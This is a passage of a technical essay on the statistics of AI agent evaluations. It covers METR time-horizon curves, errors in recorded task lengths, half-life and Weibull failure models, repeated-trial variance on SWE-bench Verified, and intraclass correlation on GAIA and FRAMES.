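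Real curves are much flatter than the mistimed Agent A's. Its two horizons differed by a factor of 2.4, compared with roughly 5 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper. To flatten a perfect step to Opus 4.5's slope of 0.59, $s$ would have to be about 2.7, which means only 80% of recorded lengths would be within a factor of 32 of the truth. Correcting Opus 4.5's curve for errors of the size METR found would raise its slope only to about 0.64.

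*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers judged AI output on tasks from the labour market, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. The study's success curve had a slope of only 0.27. The simulation started from a slope of 1.08 and added increasing random error to the task durations. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which the study calls implausibly large.

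METR's figures also allow a rough check of Barry's explanation for the short marginal horizons. Moss's scatter has a variance of about 2.4 ($1.55^2$). An estimated length contributes an error variance of 1.1, and a length based on two baselines contributes 0.3. Only 29% of METR's tasks have estimated lengths, so errors in length would make up about a fifth of the variance over the whole suite. Removing them would lower the scatter from a factor of 4.7 to about 4, which is far too little to explain the difference between 5 minutes and 80.

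Korenblit, a data-science student, used METR's individual human times to model the timing errors that Moss's model left out. Allowing for larger errors in the estimated lengths didn't change much. He also found that the errors in human times have heavier tails than METR's lognormal model assumes, so very large errors are more common than the figures above suggest.

An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor would not change the slope of the success curves. For example, METR says that averaging the human times with the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer. If every task became 25% longer, all the horizons would simply rise by 25%. But a bias that grows with task length would make the curves flatter or steeper. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks that nobody has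 timed, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Correcting for the errors

Because the errors in METR's recorded times can't be removed, METR estimated their effect by adding more error, using a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR multiplied the task lengths by random errors of a known size and refitted the curve, repeating this 200 times for each size of error, to see how the horizons change as the noise increases. It then extended this trend backwards, past the actual data, to estimate the horizons at zero noise.

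For Claude Opus 4.6, the results depended on which curve METR fitted. The percentages show the change from the same curve's uncorrected value.

| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Corrected 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) |
| Logistic, slope shared by all agents | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) |
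| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) |

The corrected values are closer together than the uncorrected ones, which suggests that the errors cause part of the disagreement between methods. The derivation above left the 50% horizon fixed, but here it changes because real task suites have a longest task. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, and there are no longer tasks to lower the fitted curve. METR found that length errors had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5.

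The correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. For the best agents, METR roughly guesses that the true 50% horizons are 30% lower than the published ones, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60% lower. It guesses that 80% horizons should be about 20% higher, with a range of 0 to 50%. As a cruder check, it capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

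SIMEX also assumes classical error, in which the recorded length is the true length plus an independent mistake, so the longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimates. In Berkson error, the true length is the recorded length plus an independent deviation, as when a researcher records "8 hours" for a group of tasks whose true lengths vary around eight hours. The calculation for Agent A assumed Berkson error. Classical error flattens the curve more, because it also stretches the range of recorded lengths.

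*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the SIMEX trend can rise under either kind of error, so we can't use it to tell which kind the data contain. If they are Berkson errors, extrapolating to zero noise overcorrects. In Zhao's example, with errors as large as METR's, a statistic based on repeated trials was off by 5.5% for baselines and 9.9% for estimates.

Some users may not want the correction. A manager deciding whether to delegate a task can usually only guess how long it would take a person. If those guesses are about as accurate as METR's estimates, the flattened curve predicts success at a guessed length better than the corrected one would. The correction matters for measuring the agent's reliability.

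### Telling the three causes apart

Length error, task scatter and instability can all produce the same curve. Take three agents with the same 50% horizon. The first has a fixed cut-off, but the recorded task lengths contain errors with a spread of $s = 1.05$. The second has correctly timed tasks, but its cut-off varies from task to task with the same spread. The third draws a new cut-off for each trial, also with that spread. All three have the same success rate at every recorded length, and therefore the same 50% and 80% horizons. They resemble Agents A, B and C respectively, and other data can be used to distinguish them.

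| Cause of the flat curve | Same agent repeats the task | Other agents try the task | More people are timed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | Results vary | No shared surprise | Length stays about the same |
| Task scatter, one agent only | Results repeat | No shared surprise | Length stays about the same |
| Task scatter, shared by agents | Results repeat | Also find it surprisingly hard or easy | Length stays about the same |
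| Length error | Results repeat | Also find it surprisingly hard or easy | Length moves towards the truth |

METR's repeated trials can already separate instability from the other causes. An agent's trials of one task agree much more often than the fitted curves predict, so a good part of the flatness comes from differences between tasks. However, trials launched together may also agree because they share a fault, such as a broken server. Zhao compared trials from the same batch with trials from different batches and found no clear sign that trials within a batch agreed more often. But the test was weak, and in simulations it detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

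Comparing agents separates one agent's particular strengths from difficulties that all agents share. Nguyen and Fithian give each task a difficulty common to all agents, made up of effects of its length, its family and a remainder specific to the task. They also allow one agent's trials on a task to agree more than they would from shared difficulty alone, which accounts for whatever is particular to that agent. But they assume that the human times are accurate, so any error in task length is counted as shared difficulty.

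The last two rows of the table differ only in the human data, so testing more agents or running more trials won't show whether a task is unusually hard for its length or takes humans longer than recorded. Lengths inferred from agents' results wouldn't help either. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses such results to predict human completion times for new benchmarks. This method would assign a long human time to a task that agents often failed, so real scatter would be mistaken for differences in length.

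Researchers therefore need more human times, especially for long tasks. Under METR's error model, four successful baselines per task would put 80% of estimated lengths within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length. Collecting that many for the 26 tasks of eight hours or more that nobody has been timed on would take over 800 hours of successful expert work, plus the failed attempts. Zhao also recommends testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task. This would isolate the effect of length on an agent's success, which comparisons between different tasks can't do.

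## The half-life model: failure that accumulates with task length

An agent may fail long tasks because they contain harder work, or only because they give it more chances to make a mistake. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes the second explanation for METR's results. In his model, an agent has the same small chance of failing for every minute the task would take a human.

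If the agent gets through one minute with probability $q$, it gets through $t$ minutes with probability $q^t$. Let $T_{50}$ be the length at which this equals one half. Then $q = 2^{-1/T_{50}}$, and the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Under this model, METR's 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

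The model also fixes the ratios between horizons. Setting $S(t)=p$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original study, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

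For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. These fitted better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two, but he ran no formal comparison.

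### A falling curve without a limit of skill

If Ord's model is right, an agent's characteristic curve doesn't show the limit of its skill. An agent with a half-life of one hour passes 98% of two-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. These results resemble Agent A's with a slightly less sharp cutoff, but this agent can do every kind of step. It is a version of Agent C whose risk of failure grows with task length.

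If failures accumulate with task length, generality is harder to separate from reliability. The drop in success from easy tasks to hard ones counts as variance between difficulty levels, even though small random failures cause all of it. The 2021 measure has the same problem. If difficulty is the natural logarithm of task length, every half-life curve has a spread of $\pi/\sqrt6 \approx 1.28$ and a generality of 0.78, however long the half-life. Cutting an agent's error rate tenfold would therefore raise its capability but not its generality.

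The cause of failure matters to anyone using the agent. Suppose the agent's half-life is one hour, the task takes four hours, and somebody can check the work. The agent completes the task in one attempt out of 16. If the user splits the task into four one-hour parts and has the agent redo each part until it is right, each part takes two attempts on average, for a total of eight hours' worth of work. But if the agent fails because it can't do one of the steps, splitting the task doesn't help with that step.

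In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds an argument that he intends to apply even if the failure rate isn't constant. He argues that halving the failure rate at every point in a task doubles the horizon at every success rate. Because METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds, he suggests that progress has come from lowering the failure rate throughout the task. The doubling is exact only for a constant rate, because if the rate falls during a task, halving it more than doubles the horizons. A rising skill limit would also make both horizons grow at the same speed if the scatter around that limit stayed the same.

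### Failure rates that change during a task

Ord noticed from the start that METR's human results didn't fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would give them 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. Or the results may combine people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person failed at a constant rate.

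In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The failure rate at time $t$ is $k\lambda(\lambda t)^{k-1}$. It is constant if $k=1$, which is the half-life model. It falls over time if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1.

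According to Zhao, Hamilton found a $k$ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models. At a $k$ of 0.6, the failure rate after an hour is about a fifth of the rate after a minute. These results led Ord to change his mind and write, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

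The ratio between horizons becomes

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}.$$

The table applies it to three agents with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| $k$ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 1 minute | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 99% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 94% | 9% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 86% | 22% |

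For a fixed 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, so neither a lower nor a higher $k$ is better in general. No task takes a person 0.04 seconds, which shows how far beyond the data these formulas can extrapolate.

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to be a clear case of a declining rate. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is 0.093 times its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so

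$$k = \frac{\ln 0.322}{\ln 0.093} \approx 0.48.$$

With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. But when Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to all of the model's results, $k$ was similar to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who had expected a value closer to the human one and suspected that noise was the cause.

METR's software may partly explain this, because it still penalised steep slopes at the time. In Zhao's refit on the enlarged task suite, Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.80, which implies a ratio of 0.18 and a $k$ of about 0.65, close to Hamilton's values for other agents. The tasks had also changed, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

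### How little the data separate the curves

Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. In METR's comparison on held-out task families, the Weibull did about as well as the logistic curve with a separate slope for each agent.

The Weibull and logistic curves nearly agree in the middle, where most of the information is, and diverge at the ends. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic's. The gap is smaller when both curves match Zhao's fit for Opus 4.5 at 50% and 80%, with 99% horizons of 27 seconds for the Weibull and 57 seconds for the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

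### Constant rates can look like a declining one

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks of every length and four hours on the other half. It passes 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict that it passes 4% of four-hour tasks, but it passes 25% because it still completes half of the easier ones. The failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task.

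Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. Zhao proves that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less, meaning an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks whose failure rates rise. Opus 4.5's ratio of 80% to 50% horizon, 0.093, is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising rate. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates that differed between tasks, the Weibull fit gave a $k$ of 0.53.

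Failure rates differ between kinds of task. METR found that horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Its main suite is less varied, but failure rates also differ within it because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, as described above.

Varying the length of one kind of task avoids this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did so in 10,664 runs and tested whether success declines geometrically (a constant failure rate), in a straight line, or at a threshold. The geometric shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed. How steeply success declined depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model, and such differences make pooled failure rates seem to decline. However, none of the three shapes has a gradually falling failure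 rate, so the comparison could have missed one.

### Repeating the same task

Accumulated random failure and a fixed limit of skill predict different results when an agent repeats a task. If small random failures accumulate, the agent should pass some trials and fail others when the task's length is near the agent's half-life. It should pass every trial or fail every trial if the result depends only on whether the task is within its skill.

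GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. If length alone determined the risk of failure, that half-life would give it a success rate between 40% and 63% on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. Six trials of such a task would all succeed or all fail only 3 to 7% of the time, but GPT-5's trials did so on about two-thirds of these tasks. The agreement between trials that Nguyen and Fithian measured across METR's whole suite is also higher than the fitted curves predict. Ord's model in its simplest form, with one failure rate for all tasks, can't explain this.

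Agreement between repeated trials doesn't prove that the agent lacks a skill, though. An agent with a half-life of one hour would fail all eight trials of an eight-hour task 97% of the time from accumulated errors alone. And if some tasks carry a much higher risk per minute than others, repeated trials of the same task will often agree even near the 50% horizon.

Zhao's test allows for such differences between tasks. Let a task have its own risk $r$, so that one trial succeeds with probability $e^{-rt^k}$. Then two trials both succeed with probability

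$$\left(e^{-rt^k}\right)^2 = e^{-2rt^k} = e^{-r(2^{1/k}t)^k}.$$

The chance of passing a task twice equals the chance of passing once on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This factor doesn't depend on $r$, so it still applies after averaging over tasks, provided that the mix of risks is the same at every length. If failure rates are constant, requiring two passes halves the 50% horizon. If they decline over the course of a task, the horizon falls by more than half. If a fixed limit of skill determines the outcome, the horizon doesn't change, because an agent that passes a task once always passes it again.

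The earlier versions of Agents B and C both passed 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of tasks at four lengths, and both had a 50% horizon of 32 minutes. If they must pass each task twice, B's horizon stays at 32 minutes and C's falls to about 16.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post replying to Ord, offers a fourth possibility. It assumes that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask, and that this subtask decides the result. Its model assigns $n_T$ random numbers to the task, in proportion to its length, and $n_M$ to the agent, depending on its ability. The agent passes if it has the highest number. Since every number is equally likely to be the highest, the agent's chance of passing is $n_M/(n_M+n_T)$, which is a logistic curve with a slope of 1. On METR's original data, the AI models' slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and the human slope was 0.56. Errors in task length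 would explain why most are below 1.

The post doesn't consider repeated trials, but its model extends to them easily. Suppose the task keeps its numbers and the agent draws new ones each time. With $x = n_T/n_M$, the chance of passing four trials out of four is

$$\frac{24}{(1+x)(2+x)(3+x)(4+x)}.$$

The table shows how many times shorter each explanation makes the 50% horizon when every trial must succeed.

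| Explanation or data | Two trials | Four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of skill | 1 | 1 |
| Hardest subtask decides | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Constant failure rate | 2 | 4 |
| Declining failure rate, $k=0.6$ | 3.2 | 10 |
| METR's data | 1.2 to 1.7 | 2.3 to 2.4 |

The two-trial figures in the last row are Zhao's estimates for the models with the longest horizons. The four-trial figures are averages across models from an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites. Both sets of figures fall between the predictions for a fixed skill limit and a constant failure rate, and far from those for a declining failure rate. They are closest to the predictions of the hardest-subtask model, but the match is rough and could be a coincidence.

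Zhao's 95% interval did not lie entirely on the declining side for any model. Among the strongest models, it lay entirely on the rising side for all five on METR's original suite and nine of ten on the enlarged one. The second result is fragile, because it held for none of the ten when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that trials of the same task are independent. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code, so an independent replication would be worthwhile.

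A $k$ above 1 doesn't have to mean that agents deteriorate as they work, either. That interpretation assumes a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks also contain harder steps, $k$ can exceed 1 even when the agent is as reliable at the end of a task as at the beginning. In his reply to the hardest-subtask post, Ord similarly suggested giving each subtask its own chance of success. He called his constant rate a null hypothesis that he expected better models to outperform.

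Running an agent on shorter and longer versions of the same task, as Zhao recommends, would show how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. Testers could also insert errors to see whether the agent recovers from them. An agent that usually corrects inserted errors but still fails the same long task every time probably lacks a skill the task requires.

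## Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified and GAIA

Most published benchmark scores come from a single run, in which the agent attempts every task once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much such a score varies between runs of the same agent. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent tries to resolve a software issue reported on GitHub, and automated tests check the fix.

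The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and Devstral-2 (a larger coding model). They ran each model in two *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym has more features. They ran each combination of model and scaffold at two *temperatures*. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

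The table gives the average score in percent and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
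| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation is more useful, because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. A paper that reports a rise from 31% to 33% on one run each may therefore have improved nothing. The researchers calculate how many runs per agent it takes to detect a true gain of $\Delta$ when the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$:

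$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The approximation uses the customary 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 2 runs, a gain of 2 points takes 9, and a gain of 1 point takes 36.

### Where the runs diverge

Runs differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Rounding errors depend on how the hardware splits up and groups its calculations, and a tiny difference can change which word is most likely. The table even seems to show more variation at temperature 0, but this may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is only accurate to within about a quarter.

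The researchers compared runs token by token (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how a component of the web framework Django steps through pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

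Early divergence can't explain which tasks have unstable results. Devstral-2's runs on nano-agent also diverge early, yet all five attempts gave the same result on about 73% of tasks. The researchers expect variation to grow on longer tasks, since small differences have more time to build up, but they didn't test this.

### The standard error of a benchmark score

How far a score can be trusted depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of an average score $\bar p$ over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each:

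$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[p_t(1-p_t)]}{N}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities $p_t$ between tasks, which matters because the testers could have picked other tasks. The second term is the instability divided by the number of runs. Averaging over $M$ independently chosen tasks divides both terms by $M$.

The $\tau^2$ term belongs in the formula only if testers want the score to apply to a wider population of tasks. If they only want to know how the agent does on this benchmark, the choice of tasks isn't a source of error, and only the instability term remains.

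Of the three invented agents with 40 tasks, A and B each have a $\tau^2$ of 0.25 and an instability of zero, while C has a $\tau^2$ of zero and an instability of 0.25. The standard errors are as follows.

| Agent | Wider population, 1 run | Wider population, 8 runs | These 40 tasks, 1 run | These 40 tasks, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.028 |

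Seven more runs make C's score almost three times as precise but add nothing for A or B, which only repeat their earlier results.

The formula assumes that testers draw the tasks at random. If they instead take ten tasks from each of the four difficulty levels, A's standard error falls to zero even for the wider population, because any ten tasks from a level would give A the same result. B's stays at 0.079, because another ten tasks might include more or fewer of the kind that B can solve. Fixing the number of tasks at each level removes the variance between levels and leaves only task scatter and instability.

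Treating all 320 trials as independent is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 0.028 for every agent, which is right for C but far too small for A and B if the score is meant to generalise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities that varied widely between tasks. Pooling the runs gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure was 0.073.

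The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate instability on SWE-bench Verified. All ten runs of a configuration used the same 500 tasks, so the variance between their scores should be the average instability divided by 500. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 0.015, which implies an instability of $500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.11$. The total variance for a score of 34.4% is $0.344 \times 0.656 \approx 0.23$, so instability makes up about half of it. The share averages 0.49 over the 12 configurations, give or take about 0.07. If tasks vary independently within a run, these agents are about halfway between C and an agent whose results never change. A fault that affected many tasks at once, such as an overloaded server, would make the share look larger.

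The same relation limits how much a high score can vary. On 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation between runs is at most 2.2 percentage points for an agent that averages 50% and 1.3 for one that averages 90%.

### When to buy runs and when to buy tasks

Suppose testers can afford $B$ trials in total and can choose how to divide them between tasks and runs. Since $B = NM$, the variance becomes

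$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[p_t(1-p_t)]}{B}.$$

The second term no longer depends on how trials are divided between tasks and runs, so the best way to estimate performance on a wider population of tasks is to run as many tasks as possible once each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give an example with 400 trials, where the variance between tasks is five times the instability. Using 100 tasks with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. By the same formula, 400 tasks with one run each would lower it by another 47%.

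In practice there may not be 400 tasks, or new ones may cost much more than runs, because somebody has to write them and check that the grader works. If each new task costs as much as $c$ runs, the best number of runs per task is

$$N = \sqrt{c\,\frac{E[p_t(1-p_t)]}{\tau^2}}.$$

The two kinds of variance are roughly equal on SWE-bench Verified, so if a task costs as much as 25 runs, testers should run each task about five times. For A and B the formula gives zero, so one run is enough. For C the formula sets no upper limit on the number of runs, because every task is equally informative.

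Extra runs are also the right choice when testers want to know about performance on the benchmark's own tasks, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a change helped on the same 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, ten runs instead of one reduce the standard error on those tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5, but the standard error for similar tasks in general only falls from 2.1 points to about 1.6. Testers also need at least two runs to measure instability, however many tasks they have.

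Comparing two agents on the same tasks usually takes fewer trials than measuring either one precisely, because a task that is hard for both doesn't affect the difference between them. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. On 104 booking tasks, the average score rose from 0.534 ± 0.033 to 0.627 ± 0.035, and they reported a gain of 0.093 ± 0.011. If the two scores had come from unrelated sets of tasks, the error on the gain would have been 0.048.

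The small error, though, seems to apply to the gain on these 104 tasks and not to booking tasks in general, because instability alone would produce an error of 0.011 with 20 runs per task, the fewest that the paper's other results allow. The model improved on 62 of the tasks, got worse on 24 and stayed the same on 18, so another set of tasks could give a noticeably different gain.

### The intraclass correlation

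Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of consistency next to every accuracy score. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in single-trial scores that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, the same quantity as $\tau^2$, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within tasks, which is the instability. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the ICC to check whether a test gives the same patient the same result twice. The ICC is also the correlation between two trials of the same task. Their covariance is $E[p_t^2]-E[p_t]^2$, which is the variance between tasks, and dividing it by the total variance gives the ICC.

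In the three-part decomposition, the ICC is the sum of the variance between difficulty levels and the task scatter, divided by the total variance. Agents A and B therefore both have an ICC of 1, and C has an ICC of 0. The ICC detects instability, but it can't distinguish a general agent from a specialised one.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured it on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, in October 2025. GAIA has 165 questions with short, definite answers that require reasoning, calculation or tools. Its 53 Level 1 questions take up to five steps, its 86 Level 2 questions take five to ten steps and several tools, and its 26 Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. FRAMES has 824 questions whose answers must be put together from several documents, and the researchers drew 50 of them at random. They ran nearly all agents 64 times on each question.

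The table gives the GAIA results for two models with web search. The instability figures follow from the paper's ICCs and variances between questions.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | ICC | Instability | GPT-5 accuracy | ICC | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |

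The paper follows a clinical guideline that calls an ICC below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and above that good. It concludes from the Level 3 results that GPT-5 is both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o. But GPT-5's answers to the Level 3 questions vary about twice as much between trials as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o fails so many of these questions every time that its results have little variance, and most of that variance comes from the few questions it sometimes gets right. Its ICC is therefore low even though its results are fairly predictable. An agent that failed every question would be perfectly consistent, but both variances would be zero and its ICC would be undefined.

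On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight set-ups. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy (77.3%) and the lowest ICC, while GPT-4o with search had an accuracy of 63.5% and the highest ICC. Instability was higher for GPT-5 (about 0.09) than for GPT-4o (about 0.06), which is consistent with the ICCs in this case.

These results don't fit well with the paper's advice that developers should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. Suppose an agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest, and an update lets it pass each of the failed tasks half the time. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, while its ICC falls from 1 to 0.33. The rule would reject this update even though it is a clear improvement. To judge whether a gain is real, developers need its standard error, which the ICC doesn't provide.

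Some of the measured instability may also come from the test itself. A trial that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure, so a slow server could turn a pass into a fail. Another language model, o4-mini, judged the answers, and the researchers didn't check whether it would judge the same answer the same way twice.

### How many trials the estimate needs

Mustahsan and colleagues report that the ICC stabilizes after 8 to 16 trials per question on Levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 on Level 3. With fewer trials, it is too high. The paper estimates the variance between questions from the observed averages, so with $T$ trials the estimate includes $\sigma_w^2/T$ of run-to-run noise. Subtracting this noise removes most of the error. The table shows the ICCs for GPT-4o before and after the subtraction.

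| Trials | Level 1, published | Level 1, corrected | Level 3, published | Level 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the correction, two trials per question would have been enough on Level 1 and about eight on Level 3.

Running more trials can't make up for having few questions. The standard formula assumes normally distributed scores, so it is only a rough guide here, but it gives a standard error of about 0.06 for an ICC of 0.3 from 26 questions, even with 64 trials. Reaching the paper's target of 0.03 would take over 100 questions. The paper's own formula gives a standard error that shrinks towards zero as trials increase, however few questions there are. That can't be right, since the paper treats its questions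 as a sample from a larger population.

### The same agent on a different mix of tasks

The ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The earlier version of Agent C passes 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of trials at four task lengths, and has the same chance of passing every task of a given length. On a benchmark with tasks of only one length, its ICC would be 0, because it is equally likely to pass every task. With equal numbers of tasks at all four lengths, the variance between tasks is 0.10 and the instability is 0.15, so the ICC is 0.40. If the testers kept only the shortest and longest tasks, the ICC would rise to 0.64, even though the agent had not changed.

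ICCs from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable as measures of the agent. GPT-4o with search had a higher ICC on FRAMES than on any level of GAIA, but that may be because FRAMES questions are more mixed in difficulty. The ICC also depends on which questions are used from a benchmark. On a random sample of 50 GAIA questions, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.671, higher than on any single level. Combining the figures for the three levels gives only about 0.61 for all 165 questions, so the sampled questions were probably unusually varied in difficulty.

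Reporting $\sigma_w^2$ alone doesn't avoid the problem. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails contribute no instability, so adding them lowers the average. For the coin-flipper above, $\sigma_w^2$ falls from 0.15 with all four lengths to 0.09 with only the shortest and longest.

### Repeat runs in late 2026

Sediqin and colleagues ran a newer agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that allows partial credit. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, which gives an ICC of 0.78. This is good by the clinical guideline, but of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 in all five runs. The ICC is high mainly because the agent never passed the other 63 tasks.

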